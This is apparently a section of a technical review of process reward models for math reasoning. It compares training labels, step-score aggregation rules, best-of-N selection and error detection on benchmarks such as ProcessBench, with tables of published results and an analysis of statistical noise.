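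The four PRMs differed much less in how well they ranked steps overall. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, each scored a random correct step higher than a random wrong one between 75.7% and 76.6% of the time. This measure counts every step after the first error as wrong, which suits value scores because they tend to stay low after a mistake. Adding progress therefore seems to help a PRM locate the error more than it helps tell good steps from bad ones in general.

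### Target, written reasoning or filtering

In all three studies that tested error detection, at least one relative label beat plain rollout labels, but the gains differ widely. Adding progress to value gained 8.9 points in the contrastive experiment and 0.8 points for the 7B classifier in *StepWiser*. A likely reason is that the contrastive experiment started from soft labels, which are low for sound steps on hard problems and so left more for progress to correct than hard labels did. None of the studies trained a PRM on human correctness labels for the same solutions, so they don't show whether progress is a better target than correctness.

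Other training choices often mattered more than the label. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) marked every step of a solution as right or wrong according to its final answer, without annotating steps individually. These labels are very noisy, so their PRM divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for uncertain steps, and training usually counts probability in the buffer as matching either label. They also gave the last step, where the label is most reliable, three times the weight.

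The table shows how much such changes raised ProcessBench F1 when the labelling rule stayed the same.

| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 1.5B | Xiong and colleagues | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Written reasoning, 7B | Xiong and colleagues | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| Written reasoning, 7B | *GenPRM* | 60.0 | 75.2 |
| Equal numbers of positive and negative labels, 7B | Xiong and colleagues | 47.9 | 60.5 |
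| Ranking loss instead of cross-entropy, value labels | *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Buffer and extra weight on the last step | Sun and colleagues | 28.5 | 49.1 |

Written reasoning improved both 7B judges more than any change of label did. GenPRM's gain came partly from the format and partly from learning from a much stronger judge, since QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, wrote its training analyses. StepWiser had no such teacher and developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

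Written reasoning may also be what makes relative labels useful, since their large lead in *StepWiser* appears only in the 7B judge that reasons before its verdict. But the classifiers lacked both written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The researchers used only ratio labels when they trained a judge with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning, so it is unclear which of the two matters.

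Balancing the labels does not explain the lead, because the gap is about as large without it. The 7B judges trained without balancing scored 40.0 with hard labels, 49.4 with value plus progress and 47.9 with ratios. Balancing could have put hard labels at a disadvantage, since they are positive more often than ratio labels and so lose more positive examples. On the MATH part, the judge with value-plus-progress labels found 44.8% of the errors and the one with hard labels found 34.0%, while both accepted about 79% of the sound solutions. This difference is consistent with hard labels letting repairable errors through.

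*StepWiser* and the contrastive experiment both showed gains without filtering by a judge, so that isn't necessary either. GenPRM has no unfiltered run, so the effect of its filter is unknown. GenPRM's 2.0-point gain from the label is also small compared with how much scores can vary between training runs. When Sun and colleagues increased their training data from 20% to 40% of the full set, F1 fell from 49.1 to 41.7, then rose to 53.0 with the full set.

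The ranking loss in the table comes from *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024). It trains a PRM to rank the steps of a solution correctly instead of predicting a fixed target for each. With this loss, plain value labels reached 37.9 on ProcessBench, above the 36.6 for value plus progress with the ordinary loss. Comparing steps with one another may remove the effect of a problem's difficulty, much as progress does. Error detection improved, but answer selection did not, as best-of-8 accuracy fell from 45.4% to 44.0%.

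Labels may also work without measuring change, as long as they are stricter than "any rollout succeeds". *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* reports that, late in solutions, success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. If the success rate after a wrong step were 0.10, a hard label that accepts a step when any of 16 rollouts succeeds would miss most errors, while a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would catch nearly all of them.

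Earlier attempts at stricter cut-offs made results worse, both for Zhang and colleagues and in *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which used 16 rollouts per step on problems with images. But those cut-offs may have mainly penalised correct steps on hard problems, and *StepWiser* and *GenPRM* both excluded problems that their models never solved, so strictness might do less harm there. Neither study tried a stricter fixed cut-off, so some of the advantage of their relative labels could come from strictness alone.

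## How the test procedure changes which target wins

In Qwen's comparison of label sources, the PRMs' ranking in answer selection was almost the reverse of their ranking in error detection. The answer-selection ranking depends partly on how the test combines step scores into a solution score. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores in the main tables, and in an appendix they repeat the test using the minimum score and using the last step's score.

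The appendix reports results for two PRMs trained from the same 7B Qwen model, one on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on PRM800K's human labels. Both chose among the same eight solutions per problem. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks.

| Scoring rule | Rollout labels, 7B generator | Human labels, 7B generator | Rollout labels, 72B generator | Human labels, 72B generator |
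|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Minimum | 64.9 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Last step | 65.4 | 64.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 |

Either of the two PRMs can come out ahead, depending on how they are tested. With the smaller generator, the PRM trained on human labels wins under the product and the minimum, and the PRM trained on rollout labels wins under the last score. With the larger generator, the PRM trained on rollout labels wins under all three rules. It also wins under all three on a set of Chinese benchmarks with the 7B generator, by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

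The result with the larger generator depends on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM, where the PRM trained on rollout labels leads by 3.1 to 4.3 points. On the other six benchmarks, it leads by 0.3 points under the last score but trails by 0.4 under the product and 0.5 under the minimum. The 7B generator shows the same pattern with or without MMLU STEM. The scoring rule therefore has a more consistent effect than it appears to have in the full averages.

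### Why the last score suits value estimates

This pattern fits the advice of Zhang and colleagues to score a solution by its last step when the step scores are value estimates. In an invented example, two solutions to the same problem get these value estimates:

- Solution A: 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95
- Solution B: 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45

Solution A looks unpromising at first but is almost certainly right by the end, while B is more likely wrong than right. Yet B has the higher minimum score (0.40 against 0.25) and the higher product (0.029 against 0.027), so A wins only when the solutions are ranked by their last score. If the scores were probabilities that each step is correct, A's first two steps would be good reasons to reject it.

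According to Zhang and colleagues, the last score worked significantly better for several PRMs trained on rollouts. Their appendix doesn't bear this out for three released PRMs of that kind. These are the results with the 7B generator:

| PRM | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

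With the 72B generator, the last score is 2.8 and 1.8 points worse than the product for the two RLHFlow models. Much of the gap again comes from MMLU STEM, where the RLHFlow model trained on Mistral data gets 83.4% with the product and 67.1% with the last score. Without that benchmark, the two gaps shrink to 0.5 points and zero. The final step of a multiple-choice solution often just matches a result to a letter, and PRMs trained on word problems and competition problems may not score such steps reliably. This can't explain every exception, because with the 7B generator the product remains 1.2 points better than the last score for the RLHFlow model trained on DeepSeek data.

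The unsupervised PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues, which judges correctness, is also an exception. The last score did slightly better than the product, averaging 40.7% against 40.6% with one small generator and 24.7% against 23.7% with another. The margins of error on the individual benchmarks were as large as 1.6 points, so this is at most weak evidence against the theory.

The best rule differs in other studies too. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean and the minimum work well in mathematics and the maximum works poorly. In *ToolComp* (2025), which tests models that use tools, the maximum was by far the best rule. The maximum had also worked best with soft labels in the MiPS experiments. Comparing training targets under a single rule is therefore risky, especially if the rule was chosen because it suits one of them.

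### Right answers with wrong steps

Best-of-N and error detection call for different behaviour when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found them among the right-answer solutions in every part of ProcessBench:

| Part of ProcessBench | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
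| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model was notably worse than the rest.

Rejecting solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step improves a PRM's score in first-error detection, but it does not help in best-of-N and can hurt. Suppose only one of eight solutions to an olympiad problem has the right answer. On Omni-MATH, the chance that this solution contains a wrong step is about one in two. If it does, a perfect judge of steps will reject all eight and have little basis for choosing among them, while a PRM that overlooks the error can still pick the right answer. If the solution is sound, both the perfect judge and a PRM that only recognises right answers will pick it.

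Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs find the first error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found it in 3.8% of them, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Qwen's released 7B model in 53.9%. These figures are averages over ProcessBench's four parts, so the seven solutions from GSM8K count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Weighting every solution equally gives 3.6%, 33.4% and 55.7%.

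These detection rates are more informative when compared with those for solutions that end in a wrong answer. The published accuracies are enough to calculate both. Each cell below gives the percentage of first errors found when the final answer is wrong, then the percentage when it is right.

| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 21 / 10 | 8 / 4 | 5 / 1 |
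| Human, PRM800K | 48 / 50 | 37 / 32 | 31 / 28 |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | 68 / 68 | 58 / 48 | 55 / 56 |

The PRM trained on human labels finds errors almost as often when the answer is right as when it is wrong. With Math-Shepherd labels, the detection rate is lower by half or more when the answer is right. This drop would be expected with rollout labels, which are usually positive for a flawed step that doesn't affect the answer.

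Correctness labels can pick up this bias too if the judge knows the answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared a judge that saw the reference answer with a vote among several independent verdicts on each step. The judge tended to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and to reject sound steps when it was wrong. PRMs trained on the judge's labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 scored with the voting method.

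### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some PRMs had come to assess the final answer rather than each step. When solutions are ranked by the minimum or product of their step scores, the lowest score has the most influence, so they checked which step received it in the solutions from their best-of-8 test. For four released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and the larger Skywork model, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, this would happen in 17% of six-step solutions. The share was much lower for Qwen's own PRMs.

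The researchers conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N has made them behave more like ORMs. That may be right, but an accurate value model would produce the same pattern. It should give the last step a value of 0 if the answer is wrong, because the solution can no longer be repaired, and 1 if the answer is right. The share of solutions with their lowest score at the last step should therefore be about the same as the share with wrong answers. In this test, even a majority vote was right only 66.2% of the time, so more than a third of single solutions were probably wrong. A share of 40% is close to what a good value model would give, even one that had not been optimised for best-of-N.

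In either case, if the final step usually decides which solution wins, best-of-N barely tests the quality of the earlier scores.

Jia and colleagues trained a PRM using only final answers, with the step most likely to be wrong determining the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon came to rely on the last step, giving meaningful scores only there and a trivial value everywhere else. At that step the model has the entire solution as input, so it could satisfy the training objective without locating errors.

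### Number of candidates and choice of generator

The same paper provides a good test of how the number of candidates and the choice of generator affect rankings. The table gives MATH500 accuracies for two of its PRMs, both trained from the same 7B Qwen model. Math-Shepherd uses rollout labels. ImplicitPRM is trained only on whether the final answer is right and derives its rewards from the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model assign to the text.

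| Generator | Candidates | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 18.2 | 24.6 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With eight candidates from the Qwen model, ImplicitPRM leads Math-Shepherd by 3.2 points, and only ImplicitPRM beats the vote. With 64 Qwen candidates, Math-Shepherd is slightly ahead, but both lose to the vote. With 64 candidates from Mistral, Math-Shepherd leads by 15.6 points. Testing with few candidates can therefore miss a weakness that matters with more.

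Some of these differences may depend on how well the generator matches the training data. Another cause is the generator's accuracy. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that Qwen2.5-72B solves 76.2% of the MATH500 problems more than 80% of the time. Even a random choice would usually be right on these problems, so they hardly help to distinguish PRMs. The GSM8K results in Qwen's comparison of label sources hardly help either, since all four PRMs scored 96.9% or 97.0%. A problem can separate PRMs only if some candidates are right and others are wrong, which rules out very hard problems where every candidate is wrong. Which problems meet this condition depends on the generator.

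A mismatch between a PRM and a generator matters even more in search, where the PRM affects every step. Liu and colleagues tested seven released PRMs with Llama and Qwen generators. Search guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs often did worse than a majority vote, and these PRMs usually worked better in best-of-N. The Skywork and Qwen PRMs worked better in search. The poor search results seem to conflict with the idea that value estimates are especially suited to search, but Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to solutions unlike those the PRMs were trained on, and the PRMs also had different base models.

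Searches with the same number of candidates can also use different amounts of computation. With the same nominal budget, search with one RLHFlow PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other. The PRM that led to longer solutions had been trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other. A difference in accuracy between the two could therefore come from how much text is generated during search.

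### Votes and baselines

Liu and colleagues also compared choosing the highest-scoring solution from the samples with taking a vote weighted by the scores. The figures are accuracies on MATH500.

| Method | Skywork 7B | Qwen's released 7B PRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8 | 87.6 | 0.8 |
| Highest minimum score | 83.0 | 87.4 | 4.4 |
| Highest last score | 84.4 | 87.6 | 3.2 |
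| Highest average score | 85.8 | 87.8 | 2.0 |
| Vote weighted by minimum score | 86.6 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| Vote weighted by last score | 87.0 | 87.6 | 0.6 |
| Vote weighted by average score | 86.8 | 87.6 | 0.8 |

Qwen's PRM leads by as much as 4.4 points when a single solution is chosen, but by no more than one point in a weighted vote. Even that smaller lead is probably not due to its scores, because the plain vote ignores the scores and still differs by 0.8 points between the columns. The two PRMs must therefore have been tested on different sets of solutions. Weighted voting hides almost all of the difference between them, as it may have done in the OmegaPRM experiments.

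Whether a PRM seems useful also depends on how well the majority vote does. The vote beat all four PRMs in Qwen's comparison, but in a best-of-8 test by Song and colleagues, with solutions from a QwQ reasoning model, it scored only 56.1%, while seven PRMs scored between 72.7% and 75.1%. That is surprisingly low for a vote among a strong model's solutions. One possible cause is that differently written versions of the same answer were not counted together, which would hurt the vote but not the PRMs. A large lead over such a weak baseline is poor evidence for any training target.

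### Are the differences larger than the noise?

The inverse relation in Qwen's report rests on three PRMs, trained on human labels, judge labels and Qwen's own rollout labels. If the two tests were unrelated, three PRMs would still come out in exactly opposite orders one time in six. The fourth PRM, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, came last on both tests. With all four included, the rank correlation is slightly positive, at 0.2. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.)

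Other choices affected scores about as much as the training target did. The three PRMs' best-of-8 scores span 1.0 point, while models trained on Qwen's two rollout datasets differ by 1.6 points. Changing only the scoring rule shifted the score of the PRM trained on human labels by 0.9 points and that of the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels by 1.1.

A test with finished solutions gives an idea of the random variation. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, applied two rules to the same step scores from Qwen's 7B PRM, with 32 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems. One was the product. The other was the geometric mean, which for a solution with T steps is the T-th root of the product and so removes the penalty for length. The two rules picked different solutions for 216 problems, but this rarely changed whether the answer was right:

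- For 149 problems, both picks were right.
- For 54, both were wrong.
- For eight, only the product's pick was right.
- For five, only the geometric mean's pick was right.

The product therefore led by three problems, or 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +2.0. The rules can differ greatly in which reasoning they score highest and still get similar best-of-N results, and a gap of half a point on 500 problems is very weak evidence that one rule is better.

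The product of step scores can favor a solution that omits a step, because removing a step removes a factor below 1. The same study deleted one step from a solution, rescored the shortened copy and put it in the pool in place of another candidate. Averaged over seven PRMs and two benchmarks, this changed the selected solution 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference was small with Qwen's PRM, where the selection changed on 17 of 302 MATH problems under the product and 11 under the geometric mean.

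Qwen's averages cover more than 500 problems, so they are somewhat more stable, but each benchmark counts equally regardless of size. Most of the gap between human and rollout labels comes from the 272 problems of Minerva Math. If exactly one of two PRMs is right on a tenth of those problems, the difference between the PRMs has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The observed gap of 4.8 points is therefore probably not due only to chance in the choice of problems. But the comparison has only one reported result per set of labels, so it doesn't show how much another training run or another eight samples would change the order.

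Error-detection tests also involve arbitrary choices, such as the threshold for calling a step wrong. These choices can move results by several points, but they are unlikely to reverse the gap of almost 28 points on ProcessBench between the PRM trained on PRM800K labels and the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels. In best-of-8 with the 7B generator, the same two PRMs are never more than 0.7 points apart.

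### Do the two tests rank PRMs alike?

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs and found a correlation of −0.05, measured by Somers' D. Somers' D is the share of PRM pairs that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value near zero means that the step-level score did not help predict which of two PRMs would select better answers. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, but its best-of-8 accuracy was higher than that of Qwen's 7B PRM (74.3% against 73.4%).

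Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs struggle to detect flawed solutions with correct answers. The result could also be explained by the small spread in the selection results, which had a standard deviation of only 0.81 points, compared with 6.40 for PRMBench. If the differences in selection are mostly noise, no step-level score could predict them.

Larger differences between PRMs produce a clearer relationship. The published results of Zhang and colleagues and of Jia and colleagues are enough to calculate rank correlations between ProcessBench and best-of-N:

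| PRMs compared | Selection test | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 PRMs in Qwen's report | Best-of-8, 7B generator | 0.53 |
| The same 11 | Best-of-8, 72B generator | 0.37 |
| The same 11 | Best-of-64, 7B generator | 0.60 |
| The 9 without Qwen's released PRMs | Best-of-8, 7B generator | 0.14 |
| 6 PRMs from Jia and colleagues | Average over all generators and N | 0.14 |
| The same 6 | Best-of-8, Mistral 7B | −0.09 |
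| The same 6 | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 |

None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.62 with 11 PRMs and 0.89 with six. Qwen's two released models are best at both tasks and account for most of the relationship in the first row. Among the other nine, error detection and selection are barely correlated. The last two rows differ only in the generator, yet one suggests no relationship and the other a fairly strong one.

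Liu and colleagues found a positive relationship on MATH, using the step-level scores from Qwen's report. Their fitted curve is

accuracy = 7.66 × log(step-level score) + 44.31

If the logarithm is natural, doubling the step-level score adds about 5.3 points. The comparison included the two released Qwen PRMs and also covered search, where a PRM has more influence than when it chooses among finished solutions. The PRMs with the highest step-level scores also had stronger base models, and one of them was much larger than the rest. The curve therefore shows that good PRMs tend to be good at both tasks, but not that changing the target in a way that improves error detection will also improve selection.

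The two measures can move in opposite directions during training. *SAPO* (2026) followed several kinds of verifier over repeated rounds of training for small models. The verifiers' best-of-N accuracy eventually fell, while the PRMs became steadily better at predicting step labels. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, so the PRMs came to agree more with another model, but not necessarily with human experts.

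Outside best-of-N on mathematics problems, the evidence for a link is stronger. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that judged the steps of tool-using agents more accurately also tended to judge whole attempts more accurately, though some models with similar accuracy on whole attempts differed markedly on steps. *PRIME* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how well models verify reasoning in mathematics and engineering and how much another model improves through reinforcement learning with rewards from those verifiers. Its verifiers were general reasoning models, not PRMs trained on different targets.

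*AgentProcessBench* tested a two-stage method that first filters eight attempts by their outcome and then uses step-level signals to choose among those that remain. This improved selection for every generator tested. If the outcome filter is accurate, it removes attempts with wrong answers, so a strict judge of steps cannot choose one of them over an attempt with a right answer.
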